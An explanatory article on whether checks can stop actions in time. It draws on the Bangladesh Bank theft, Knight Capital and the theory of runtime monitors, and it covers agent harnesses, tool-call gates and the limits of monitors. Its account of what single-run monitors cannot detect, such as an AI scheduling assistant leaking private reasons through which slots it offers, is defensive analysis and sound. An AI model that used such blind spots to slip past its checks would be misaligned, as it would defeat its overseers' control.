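# Whether a check can stop or reverse an action before it takes effect

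## What it takes for a check to stop an action

A check is a procedure that examines a requested action and returns a verdict on it. Banks check payment orders, election officials check vote counts, and the software around an AI agent (a language model that runs commands and uses tools) checks the actions the agent requests. A check can use a program, a person, a statistical sample or a written rule. Even a correct verdict stops an action only if it comes before the action takes effect and someone or something with the power to stop the action carries it out.

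In February 2016, thieves trying to steal from Bangladesh's central bank sent 35 payment orders to one other bank on the same day. Most of the money never left the central bank's account, some left and was returned, and the rest went to casinos.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

Bangladesh Bank holds a dollar account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) and moves money out of it by sending orders over SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for international transfers. Hackers broke into Bangladesh Bank's computers and obtained a SWIFT operator's credentials. The first false order arrived just after 9:55 a.m. New York time on Thursday 4 February 2016, according to Das and Spicer, who reconstructed the theft for Reuters later that year. Another 34 arrived over the next four hours, and the 35 orders totaled $951 million.

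The New York Fed rejected all 35 of the hackers' orders for a reason unrelated to fraud: the orders did not name the correspondent banks, the intermediaries that would pass the money along. The hackers fixed the format and sent them again. *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million* (Bentley, 2016) reported that the Fed held 30 of the resubmitted orders and approved five.

| Orders | Sum | What stopped the money | Where it ended |
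|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $850 million | The New York Fed held the orders for a sanctions review | Never left Bangladesh Bank's account |
| 1 | $20 million | Banks further along the chain queried a misspelt payee | Left for Sri Lanka and came back |
| 4 | $81 million | Nothing in time | Accounts in the Philippines, then casinos; about $15 million recovered |

Luck played a large part in stopping the 30 orders. The address of the Philippine bank contained the word Jupiter, which was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. Das and Spicer found that this match made Fed staff look harder at the orders. The tanker had nothing to do with the theft, so the sanctions alert was a false alarm. Four of the five paid orders contained the same word, but the Fed asked about those four only on Friday, after it had paid them. *Before massive Bangladesh heist,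 New York Fed feared such cyber attacks*, in Lincoln Daily News, includes a different explanation from banking sources, who told Reuters that a typing error and an unusual number of payments to private recipients had raised the alarm. Neither version explains why five orders went through and 30 did not.

The Sri Lankan payment failed because the hackers had misspelled "foundation" as "fundation" in the payee's name. According to The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*, the intermediary Deutsche Bank and a Sri Lankan bank both contacted Bangladesh Bank about the error. Financial Advisor reported that the receiving bank, Pan Asia Banking, then cancelled the payment at Bangladesh Bank's request and sent the money back.

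Warnings about the four payments to Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) in the Philippines came late or had no effect. The Fed sent Dhaka a query about 12 of the orders at the end of Thursday, when it was nearly 4 a.m. on a weekend in Bangladesh. The hackers had disabled the printer that would normally have produced it. Staff in Dhaka first read the Fed's questions at around 12:30 p.m. on Saturday, more than 32 hours later. They emailed an address that the Fed monitored only on weekdays, then tried weekday-only telephone and fax numbers. The Fed did not tell them until Monday evening in New York that it had alerted the correspondent banks. Dhaka also sent stop-payment requests directly to RCBC, which still carried out the transfers on 9 February, according to an investigation report summarised by The Daily Star.

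The Philippine government recovered about $15 million from a casino owner and returned it. The other $66.4 million was still missing in November 2026, when the Bangladeshi outlet bdnews24 reported that the court had postponed the deadline for the police investigation report for the hundredth time.

### Proposals, commit points and verdicts

A *proposal* is an action that someone or something has requested but that has had no effect yet. Each of the 35 messages was a proposal when it reached New York. The *commit point* is the moment after which the action has its effect and nobody can simply withhold it. AI agents have the same two stages. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model that proposes actions and a harness, the software around the model, that executes them. The model's output is only text until the harness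 runs it, so the harness is a natural place for a check.

A payment that passes through several banks has several commit points. The Fed had already taken the $20 million out of Bangladesh Bank's account and sent it on, but the payee in Sri Lanka never got it. It was too late to prevent the debit, but not too late to keep the money from the thieves. Whether a check happens in time therefore depends on which effect it is meant to prevent.

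The case also had three different outcomes. The New York Fed *blocked* 30 orders before they had any effect. Pan Asia *cancelled* one while it was still pending further down the chain. The casino owner's $15 million was *compensation*, a new action that offsets an effect nobody can erase, and it covered less than a fifth of the $81 million. Cancelling and compensating depend on other conditions, such as whether someone can still reach the money.

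A check is *binding* if its refusal prevents the action and *advisory* if it only informs. The format test in New York was binding because no order could go out without a correspondent bank. Dhaka's stop-payment requests to RCBC turned out to be advisory. An *audit* examines actions after the commit point, so it can detect a bad action and lead to punishment but cannot prevent it. The Fed's monitoring for unusual transactions was largely an audit. Former employees told Das and Spicer that the bank typically reviewed payments the day after they were requested, while credit card companies can spot odd patterns in real time.

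When a check gives no answer, a *fail-closed* system holds the action and a *fail-open* system lets it go ahead. The Fed's query was fail-closed for the 30 held orders, which stayed unpaid while Dhaka had not replied. The five paid orders are harder to classify. *New York Fed questioned after hack on Bangladesh account* reports that Carolyn Maloney, a member of Congress, asked why the Fed had requested reconfirmation of all 35 orders and then executed five without waiting for it. If that is what happened, the check failed open. Das and Spicer's chronology puts the query about the paid orders after the payment, in which case it was an audit from the start.

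*Complete mediation*, a term from computer security, means that every path to an effect passes through the check. Human review at the Fed did not meet this condition, because the Fed's system executed most orders automatically and staff looked mainly at those with a formatting, authentication or sanctions problem. A person who saw the whole batch could have seen that it was unusual. Bangladesh Bank had sent 285 payment instructions in the eight months to January 2016, fewer than two per working day and none of them to an individual. On 4 February it appeared to send 35 within hours, most of them to individuals.

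### Verification as an enforced verdict

Engineers and AI researchers use "verification" for several things, only some of which can stop an action. A formal proof of correctness shows mathematically, usually before a program runs, that every possible run will satisfy some property. A confidence score estimates how likely an answer is to be right. It affects the answer only if another component compares the score with a threshold and acts on the result.

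Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, a design for language-model agents, use the word in a narrower sense. Their checks each decide a question about one piece of output in one run, with no guarantee about other runs. They require four things of a check:

1. The verdict comes from a component separate from the one that produced the work.
2. The verdict is binding. A controller, ordinary program code that decides what happens next, enforces it, and the model does not receive it as advice that it may ignore.
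3. Each verifier inspects work at one level of the specification (the overall request, the plan or the single step), so that a rejection shows where the fault arose.
4. Each level allows a limited number of rejections. When these run out, the agent declines to answer and names the level that failed.

The second condition matters most for stopping actions. Afoud and Wu object to ReAct, the common pattern in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. In ReAct, the same model picks the action and judges whether the result is good enough, and nothing outside the loop can reject its output.

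They also distinguish a gate, a fixed test in program code, from a judge, a call to a model for questions that no gate can settle. The judge has power because the controller enforces its verdict, not because the model is assumed to be reliable. This illustrates the difference between *authority*, the recognised right to allow or stop an action, and the ability to judge it. People and institutions can just as easily have one without the other. For example, Bangladesh Bank knew by Saturday afternoon that the orders were false, but it still needed other banks to act.

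The evidence for the design is thin so far. Afoud and Wu ran 47 trials on five multi-step questions with a small model. The two versions without verification answered none of ten questions, while a version with gates and no separate planning stage answered eight of ten and declined the other two. But the verified versions also had loop controls, including one that blocks identical repeated actions, and Afoud and Wu concede that this control alone could plausibly have prevented the endless repetition that made the unverified versions fail. No version gave a confident wrong final answer, so the pilot didn't test whether the checks would have stopped one.

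One of their runs shows that a binding check can still approve wrong results. The agent had to trace a chain from a man's birthplace to a navigator and then to an explorer. It got the second and third links wrong, but the gates passed every completed step because each result was non-empty, had the expected type and appeared in a retrieved text.

### Four conditions and their product

For a check to stop a bad action, four things must all hold.

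The check has to see the action. An order that executes automatically never comes before a human reviewer, however sharp the reviewer is.

A check can stop an action only if its *check latency* (the time from proposal to enforced verdict, including any wait in a queue) is shorter than the action's *time to effect* (the time from proposal to commit point). An approval can also come too early. If the facts or permissions behind it change before the action takes effect, the approval is a *stale verdict*.

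To stop a faulty action, a check has to recognise the fault. The New York Fed's *Statement on Media Reports About Bangladesh* (2016) stressed that SWIFT had "fully authenticated" the payment orders. The US Department of Justice later said in a criminal complaint that the messages were authenticated but Bangladesh Bank had not authorised them. Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's general counsel, wrote that its procedures "are not designed to protect our customers from an unauthorized transfer" (quoted in *Bangladesh reserve heist*). The procedures tested for sanctions violations. A monitor that watches a single run cannot detect some faults, even in principle.

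A check also stops an action only if whoever is carrying out the action obeys the verdict. RCBC, for example, received requests to stop and paid anyway. Who has the right to insist on that obedience is a separate and often disputed question.

Taking only the bad actions, the chance of stopping one is a product of four probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it:

P(stopped) = P(seen) × P(in time | seen) × P(recognised | seen, in time) × P(obeyed | seen, in time, recognised)

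If the four values are 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.99, their product is about 0.76. Out of 1,000 bad actions, 950 reach the check, 855 of those get a verdict in time, about 770 of those verdicts are right, and the system stops 762 actions. The other 238 take effect, although no single value is below 0.90. The *miss rate*, the share of bad actions that a check lets through, is 10 percent for the detector tested alone and 24 percent for the whole system.

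Since no factor can exceed 1, the product cannot exceed the smallest factor. If only half of all bad actions pass through the check, it stops only half of them, even with perfect recognition, instant verdicts and perfect obedience. Raising a factor from p to 1 multiplies the product by 1/p, so perfecting the lowest factor raises the product most. In the example, perfect recognition would raise the total from 0.76 to 0.85, while perfect obedience would raise it only to 0.77.

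The rates in the formula are conditional, and multiplying four rates from four separate tests instead can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose a check returns quick verdicts on half of all bad actions but misses every one of them, and recognises the other half but always too late. Tested separately, it scores 0.5 for speed and 0.5 for recognition, which suggests that it stops a quarter of bad actions, when in fact it stops none. The New York Fed came close to this on the five orders it paid. Its automatic tests were fast but could not detect this kind of fraud, and the manual review that could detect it came afterwards.

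A check is less likely to stop an attacker who can try repeatedly. If it has a 0.76 chance of stopping each attempt and the attempts are independent, it has about a one in four chance of stopping five in a row. Real attempts are rarely independent, and an attacker who learns from a refusal has better odds than that. The refusal of the hackers' first 35 orders was binding but applied only to those messages, so the hackers could correct the format and try again the same day.

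The product also doesn't measure how often a check stops acceptable actions. A check that refuses everything in time scores a perfect 1, but its *false block rate*, the share of acceptable actions that it stops, is also 1. A bank that handles about $800 billion of payments a day could not operate with such a check. Shehriyar Antia, a former New York Fed policy adviser, told Reuters that the bank has to balance letting customers pay on time with preventing obvious fraud.

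## Which actions a monitor can stop in principle

Some rules cannot be enforced by any check that works by watching a system run, however fast and accurate it is. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) established a limit for one common kind of automated check, the *monitor*, which runs alongside a program, receives each step just before it is carried out, and halts the program if the step would break a rule. Firewalls and the access controls in operating systems work this way. The monitor has a record of the steps so far and the proposed next step, but no information about what the program would do later or what it would have done with other inputs.

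Researchers usually hold a monitor to two standards. It is *sound* if it prevents every run that breaks the rule, and *transparent* if it leaves alone every run that obeys the rule. Transparency is needed because a monitor could otherwise meet the first standard by halting every program before its first step. In the strict sense, a monitor *enforces* a rule only if it is both sound and transparent, which means that its miss rate and false block rate are both zero.

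### Schneider's argument

Schneider first defines a rule very broadly, as any condition on the whole set of runs that a program could produce. He then narrows this definition in three steps.

1. A monitor watches one run at a time. The rule must therefore sort each run into acceptable or unacceptable by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
2. A monitor cannot look ahead. Suppose a run breaks the rule at some point but would obey it again if it continued in the right way. The program might stop at exactly that point, so the monitor has to keep the run from getting there. In an enforceable rule, then, a violation is permanent: once a history breaks the rule, so does every continuation of it.
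3. A monitor has to step in at some definite moment, so every run that breaks the rule must do so after a finite number of steps.

A rule that meets all three conditions is a *safety property*. Informally, it requires that nothing bad ever happens. A halting monitor can enforce only safety properties.

Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file. It allows everything before the first read, and after that it halts the program at the first attempt to send. Any violation occurs within a finite number of steps (a file read, perhaps some other steps, then a send), and nothing the program does later can repair it. The monitor must catch every file read and every send, which is called complete mediation, but Schneider warns that some ways of sending a message may be "buried deep within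 the bowels of the target".

A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, for example that a customer who pays eventually gets the service. However long the customer has waited, the seller might still deliver, so no finite history proves a violation and a monitor never has grounds to step in. The monitor can enforce a weaker rule, that after taking payment the seller may do nothing except deliver, but a seller who takes the money and does nothing obeys that rule.

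The two definitions can be written compactly. Let R(σ) mean that run σ obeys the rule, and let σ′ ≤ σ mean that σ′ is a beginning of σ, or all of it:

Safety: if not R(σ), then there is a finite σ′ ≤ σ such that not R(τ) for every τ with σ′ ≤ τ

Liveness: for every finite σ there is a τ with σ ≤ τ such that R(τ)

Schneider showed that every rule a halting monitor can enforce is a safety property, but such a monitor cannot enforce some safety properties. His example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a shared resource. This is a safety property because a violation shows in a finite history, once the limit has passed. The monitor can halt the program, but time keeps passing, so the wait can still exceed the limit. If the rule counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, because halting the program also stops the count.

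### Actions that a monitor can only observe

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turned this exception into a general theory. It divides actions into *controllable* ones, which a monitor can prevent, and *only observable* ones, which a monitor can record but not prevent. Its main example has five actions: fail, login, request, deliver and tick. The monitor can prevent login, request and deliver. Nobody can prevent a tick, which the system reports each time one unit of time passes. The paper also treats a failure as only observable, because a monitor that could prevent failures would do so.

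A monitor can enforce the rule that nobody may log in for at least three time units after a failure, because only a login can violate the rule and the monitor can refuse logins. A failure can come just before a clock tick, so three ticks may cover little more than two full units. Basin and colleagues therefore count a login as a violation if three or fewer ticks separate it from the failure. If someone tries to log in after a failure and three ticks, the monitor refuses, but it allows logins again after a fourth tick.

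A rule might require a delivery within three time units, or ticks, of every request. The monitor has to accept the history "request, tick, tick, tick" because a delivery could still arrive before the next tick. If a fourth tick comes instead, the rule is broken and the monitor had no chance to refuse. It could have prevented the violation by refusing the request, but then it would also refuse requests that the system was going to fulfil on time, so it would not be transparent.

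Both rules are safety properties in the ordinary sense, and both have the same three-unit limit. They differ in the action that completes the violation. Basin and colleagues accordingly tighten the definition of safety, so that every violation must already be beyond repair at the end of some finite history whose last action is not an only observable one. They prove that a monitor can enforce a rule exactly when three things hold:

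- The rule is a safety property in this tighter sense.
- A computer can always work out whether a finite history is the beginning of some acceptable run.
- A run in which nothing happens is acceptable.

Unlike Schneider's conditions, these are sufficient as well as necessary.

Whether a monitor can enforce a rule about undoing also depends on which actions it can refuse. Basin and colleagues consider a system that must respond to a failure by undoing all its earlier actions in reverse order before it continues. A monitor can enforce this rule if it can refuse every action, including a failure, but not if it can only observe failures, because a second failure may occur before the system has finished undoing its earlier actions.

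### Holding an action back

Many real monitors can do more than halt a program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses monitors that can also suppress a single action or insert one that the program never requested. Its mathematical model of such a monitor is called an *edit automaton*.

A monitor that can both suppress and insert actions can hold them back. It intercepts an action and lets the program continue as if the action had happened. If the following steps complete an acceptable sequence, the monitor releases the whole sequence; otherwise, none of it takes effect outside the program. Database transactions work similarly, since a group of changes takes effect together or not at all.

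Edit automata can enforce some properties that aren't safety properties. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the example of a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. This isn't a safety property, because an unconfirmed payment might still be confirmed later. An edit automaton can enforce the rule by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives and then releasing both. If no confirmation arrives, the payment never takes effect.

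A gate that must allow or block each action immediately cannot enforce the same rule, because it may allow a payment that is never confirmed or block one that was about to be. Ray studies such gates for AI agents' tool calls that have irreversible effects, such as sending money or email. He proves that, even if every check on an action returns a correct answer, a gate can enforce only safety properties, and only those whose acceptable histories it can recognise. Schneider's limit therefore applies to these newer systems too. Allowing the gate to substitute a different action does not let it enforce any more properties.

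Ligatti and colleagues also describe how far holding back can go. Edit automata can enforce nearly every rule with the following feature, which they call *infinite renewal*: an endless run that obeys the rule keeps returning to points at which the history so far is acceptable, while an endless run that breaks the rule reaches only finitely many such points. At each of these points the monitor can release what it has been holding. All safety properties have this feature, and so do some liveness properties and some rules that are neither. (A practical monitor also needs the rule to be decidable and to accept an empty run.)

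A monitor that holds back actions until it can safely release them cannot enforce the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. A program could open resource 1, open resource 2, close 1, open 3, close 2, and continue this way forever. It eventually closes each resource, but after the start at least one is always open, so the monitor never reaches a point where it can release the actions it holds. If there is only one resource, the monitor can enforce the rule, because each opening and closing forms a complete transaction.

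A more serious practical limit is that a monitor can hold back an action only if the program can continue without the action's real effect. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a monitor that must see what a program does with the reply to an email before it can decide whether to permit the email. The monitor would have to pretend to send the email, wait for the reply, watch what the program does and then perhaps cancel the email. But no reply will come unless the email is really sent, and then it is too late to hold it back. Similarly, an action whose effect depends on its timing may do something different if the monitor releases it later.

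How much edit automata add in practice therefore depends on the action. A payment order can wait in a queue for a confirmation, as 30 of the Bangladesh Bank orders did in New York, but a query to an outside database cannot wait if the program needs the answer for its next step. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2025) calls the ability to buffer actions in this way unrealistic, and later models have dropped it. This criticism seems too sweeping for payments and database changes, but it is fair for a model in which a monitor can hold back every action.

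### Blocking actions and causing them

*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) divides actions into four classes by whether a monitor can block them and whether it can start them. A monitor can do both with a *controllable* action and neither with an *observable* one. It can block but not start a *suppressible* action, and start but not block an *insertable* one. The table classifies five everyday actions, based on typical assumptions about the system.

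| Action | Can the monitor block it? | Can the monitor start it? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a file | Yes | Yes | Controllable |
| Sending an email | Yes | No | Suppressible |
| Pausing before handling a request | No | Yes | Insertable |
| Erasing a customer's record, if the monitor has an erase command but no veto | No | Yes | Insertable |
| A minute passing | No | No | Observable |

Researchers use these terms differently. Basin and colleagues use "controllable" to mean only that a monitor can block an action, which Khoury and Hallé call "suppressible". Khoury and Hallé call email suppressible because a monitor can stop it from going out. Ligatti and colleagues call it unsuppressible because a monitor cannot pretend to have sent it, though the two groups agree about what a monitor can do with an email.

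The earlier theories are special cases of this scheme. Schneider's monitor treats every action as suppressible, the edit automaton treats every action as controllable, and Basin and colleagues allow a mixture of suppressible and observable actions. Khoury and Hallé prove that giving a monitor more power over any action never shrinks the set of rules it can enforce. If every action is merely observable, the monitor can enforce only the rule that no run can break.

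The power to start actions makes some deadlines enforceable. Hublet, Lima and colleagues, in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (2024), consider a rule from European data-protection law, which they formalise as a duty to delete a person's data within 30 days of a request. It has the same form as the delivery rule that defeated Basin's monitor. Here, though, the monitor can order the deletion itself. It waits to see whether the system deletes the data unprompted, and if not, it triggers the deletion just before the deadline. A monitor could enforce the delivery rule in the same way if it could make the delivery. (It would also have to act before the next tick, so its speed becomes part of the problem.)

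*Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* gives a test for rules of the form "whenever A happens, B must happen". Such a rule is enforceable only if the monitor can suppress A or cause B. "Enforceable" requires only soundness here, so a monitor that refused every request would pass the test for the delivery rule, even though it would also block requests the system would have fulfilled.

An action's class often depends on how engineers build the system. In *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024) point out that a monitor can block the use of personal data if the software has to ask permission before each use, and can cause erasure if the database has a command for it. A company can therefore change its software when the existing controls are too weak to enforce a privacy rule. This doesn't work for every action, since no redesign will let a monitor block a clock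 tick.

All of this assumes that stopping is acceptable. Basin's third condition makes this explicit by requiring that a run in which nothing happens obey the rule. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) describes domains in which a monitor can neither halt the system nor delay its actions and has to correct the output instantly. For instance, switching off an aircraft's flight controls in mid-air would prevent a forbidden control movement but leave the aircraft unable to steer. A monitor in such a domain must be able to block a dangerous action and also have a safe one to replace it.

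### Rules that compare several runs

According to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a safeguard such as a monitor can suppress only events that the system controls, and it can base its decisions only on what it observes. Some rules depend on facts that no single run contains, so a monitor that observes only one run cannot tell whether they have been broken.

Rules about *information flow*, which restrict what an observer can learn from a system's behaviour, are the standard example of rules that a monitor cannot enforce by watching a single run. Schneider noted that whether information passes from one variable to another depends partly on what would have happened in other runs. A safety property must be decidable from each run alone, so these rules are not safety properties.

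*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an AI scheduling assistant that is authorised to share when its user is free or busy, but not why they are busy. Suppose the user has an appointment on Tuesday afternoon. In one run, the appointment is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers Wednesday morning. In another run, it is a confidential job interview and the assistant offers Thursday morning, although the same slots are free. The user is free at both times, and the assistant may share either slot. But if the reason for the appointment changed the offer, the assistant has let private information affect what it discloses.

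A monitor that sees only one run at a time provably cannot detect this. The rule is broken only when runs differ from each other, so a single run considered by itself always obeys it. Any run the monitor flags is therefore acceptable by itself, and a monitor that never raises a false alarm can flag nothing. A more capable monitor has the same limit if it sees only one run. Pandey and colleagues also had nine language models judge such a case. The models almost always approved the actions when they saw them one at a time, but flagged the problem when they saw the two runs together.

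Comparing runs helps, but it can't show for certain whether an assistant that makes random choices leaked information, because the assistant might have offered Wednesday in one run and Thursday in another by chance. Pandey and colleagues show that comparisons then give only statistical evidence of a leak, which takes many runs to collect.

A monitor can still prevent such leaks if its owner accepts a stricter rule, such as blocking every disclosure after the assistant has read private details. Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file is a rule of this kind. It prevents a program from leaking the file's contents by message, but also blocks messages unrelated to the file. For the scheduling assistant, the stricter rule could block almost everything the user wants it to do. Because of the impossibility result, the owner must choose between missing some leaks and blocking some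 harmless disclosures. How bad that choice is depends on how often the system needs to read private data before it communicates.

### Rules that a monitor cannot decide

A monitor must also be able to work out whether the next action breaks the rule. A rule might forbid starting any program that would run forever. The violation occurs in the step that starts the program, and the monitor could refuse that step. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. No monitor can therefore enforce the rule exactly, even though it is a safety property about a controllable action. A monitor can enforce a time limit instead, but this would stop some programs that would have finished later.

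The same difficulty arises when engineers check the rules themselves. A company might want to know whether its set of rules can ever block anything, since a rule that never applies is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no program can answer this for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. A program can answer it for a more restricted language in which counters only go up and each is compared only with a fixed limit. That language can still express many useful rules, such as daily payment caps and a ban on sending anything after a user revokes access.

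Many everyday rules are hard to enforce because the monitor lacks a fact it needs, not because enforcement is mathematically impossible. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) requires enforceable behaviour to be observable to the monitor, and points out that intent is not. The Bangladesh Bank orders, for example, were authenticated even though they were unauthorised. A rule against unauthorised payments has to rely on an observable substitute, such as confirmation from a second person, and is only as reliable as that substitute.

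Other rules depend on a judgement about meaning. Ray compares a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient with a ban on emailing personal information to people who are not on an approved list. Program code can apply the cap exactly by keeping a running total. It can also check the list, but someone or something has to judge whether the text contains personal information. If a language model does this, it will sometimes be wrong, so the gate will let some violations through and block some permitted emails.

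## Whether the check finishes in time

A monitor that could stop an action in principle still has to meet the timing condition:

check latency < time to effect

The check's latency includes the wait before the examination begins and the time a stop order takes to reach whatever is carrying out the action and take effect. For example, the New York Fed's query to Dhaka went unread for more than a day.

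A designer can make the check finish in time by speeding it up or by delaying the action. Some actions can't be delayed, including a clock tick and everything that follows from one.

### Holding the action or running alongside it

Some checks *hold* the action until there is a verdict. A holding check meets the timing condition automatically, but it also delays every acceptable action. If the check is fail-open and lets the action go ahead after, say, ten seconds without a verdict, the timing condition applies again, with ten seconds as the new time to effect.

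*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a holding check for AI agents. A proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools, receives each tool call and forwards it, blocks it or asks the user. If the proxy has no rule for a call, or the model that classifies the tools returns an invalid or uncertain answer, the proxy holds the call and asks the user.

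Other checks run *alongside* the action. They add no delay, but they stop a single action only if they finish before its commit point. They can only cut a series of actions short. If r actions take effect per second and the check takes L seconds after the first one to enforce a stop, about r × L actions take effect before the stop. For example, an agent that deletes two files a second will delete about 360 files if the person watching it needs three minutes to notice and stop it.

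### The queue in front of a reviewer

A reviewer who needs two minutes per case on average can handle 30 cases an hour. If 24 arrive per hour, the average time from arrival to verdict is ten minutes in the standard model of such a queue. Cases wait because they arrive irregularly. Several may come at once, and the reviewer cannot use idle time to work on cases that have not arrived yet.

The model is called M/M/1. The two Ms stand for "memoryless" arrivals and examination times, and the 1 for a single reviewer. If λ cases arrive per hour and the reviewer can handle μ per hour, with λ below μ, then the time T that a case spends waiting and under examination follows two formulas:

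Mean of T = 1 / (μ − λ)

P(T ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−(μ − λ)t)

With μ = 30, they give these results:

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time to a verdict | Verdicts within 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40% | 3 min 20 s | 78% |
| 24 | 80% | 10 min | 39% |
| 27 | 90% | 20 min | 22% |
| 29 | 97% | 1 hour | 8% |
| Above 30 | 100% | Grows without limit | Falls towards zero |

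Suppose the check runs alongside actions that take effect after five minutes. When 24 actions arrive for review each hour, only 39 percent of verdicts come in time, even though the reviewer is idle for a fifth of the day. The check therefore cannot stop more than 39 percent of the bad actions it sees, even if every verdict is right. If the stop order needs another minute to reach the system, the reviewer has only four minutes and the share falls to 33 percent.

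At 24 arrivals an hour, one case in 20 takes more than half an hour, much longer than the mean. To return 95 percent of verdicts within five minutes, capacity would have to exceed arrivals by about 36 cases an hour. This reviewer could not meet that target even with no queue, because about 8 percent of examinations take longer than five minutes.

These figures depend on several assumptions:

- Cases arrive independently of each other, at a steady average rate.
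- Examination times vary a great deal, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution).
- The reviewer takes cases in order of arrival, and no case leaves the queue early.
- The reviewer works at the same average speed however long the queue is.
- The queue has run long enough to settle into its long-run pattern.

Real queues can be faster or slower than this model predicts. If every examination took exactly two minutes, the mean time to a verdict at 24 arrivals an hour would fall from ten minutes to six. Bursts lengthen the wait. If the 35 Bangladesh Bank orders had reached this reviewer all at once, the last verdict would have come after about 70 minutes. Attackers and faulty programs tend to produce bursts, so the model probably underestimates delays during attacks and faults, when the check matters most.

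Two such reviewers with separate queues and 24 arrivals an hour each take ten minutes per case on average, including the wait. If they share one queue of 48 arrivals an hour, the average falls to about five and a half minutes, because neither sits idle while the other has cases waiting. Taking the riskiest cases first also helps, if someone can identify them before the examination. Above 30 arrivals an hour, a single reviewer who keeps the same pace falls steadily further behind. In practice, reviewers may start approving cases they have not understood, which shortens the queue but raises the miss rate.

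### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, flooded the market with unintended orders. It took 45 minutes to stop them and lost more than $460 million. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

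Knight's order router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still had a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched it on. Power Peg had originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped once it had filled the parent order, but Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 without retesting the function. As a result, when customers' orders arrived with the flag set, the eighth server kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled.

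From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to find the missed server. But it had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in one account. Their main monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions after the trades were made and was not connected to the system that sent orders. It raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. It also lagged when trading was heavy.

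The account had a $2 million limit. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in some companies and sold about $3.15 billion in others, so its positions grew by roughly $2.5 million a second on average. At that pace, the account would have passed its limit within the first second. No person watching a screen could have enforced that limit, but a program that checked each order before sending it could have.

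Staff then looked for the fault while the router kept making an average of about 1,500 trades a second. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that worked, which made things worse because the old function was still on those servers and began responding to incoming orders. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, which the SEC listed among the firm's failings. Staff could have disconnected the router without understanding the fault, so searching for the cause first needlessly increased the check latency.

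The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, already required a holding check. Brokers must have controls reasonably designed to keep an order out of the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if it appears to be an error or a duplicate. Most of Knight's controls examined orders before they reached the router, but the fault was in the router itself. The SEC faulted Knight for having no suitable control at the last point before the market, such as a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups had a shutdown that triggered when certain strategies passed their profit-and-loss limits. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

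### Checking the payee of an instant transfer

European instant payments leave no time for human review, such as the manual sanctions review that held 30 of the Bangladesh Bank orders. An instant transfer in euros has to arrive within ten seconds, at any hour of any day, and a thief can then move the money on. For these transfers, EU rules require banks to screen their customers regularly against EU sanctions lists instead of screening each payment.

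The EU also added a check, called Verification of Payee, meant to prevent payments to the wrong account. The payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the name the payer typed matches the account number, and the payer sees the answer before authorising the transfer. According to Mambu's *Verification Of Payee rulebook digest*, banks and other payment providers in the euro area have had to offer the check since 9 October 2025, and those in the rest of the EU have until 9 July 2027.

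The banks exchange these questions under the European Payments Council's *Verification Of Payee Scheme Rulebook* (2024). The answer must come back within five seconds, and preferably within one, according to the Council's website. The limit was originally three seconds, according to RedCompass Labs' *Verification of Payee Rulebook*. The check takes place before authorisation, while the payer is still filling in a form, so it does not use any of the ten seconds allowed for the transfer.

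The check is advisory, so the payer can go ahead despite a mismatch. How well it protects against fraud depends on whether people heed the warning when a fraudster may be telling them to ignore it.

The time limit is harder to meet when a company checks thousands of payees at once, for instance before paying salaries. This is the same burst problem as in the queue calculation, except that the requests go to a bank's server instead of a reviewer. The five-second limit applies to single requests. The European Payments Council was asked whether every responding bank could be expected to handle thousands of requests within seconds, possibly from several senders at the same time. It replied that a working group would look into guidance on bulk requests in the second half of 2025.

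### Revoked website certificates

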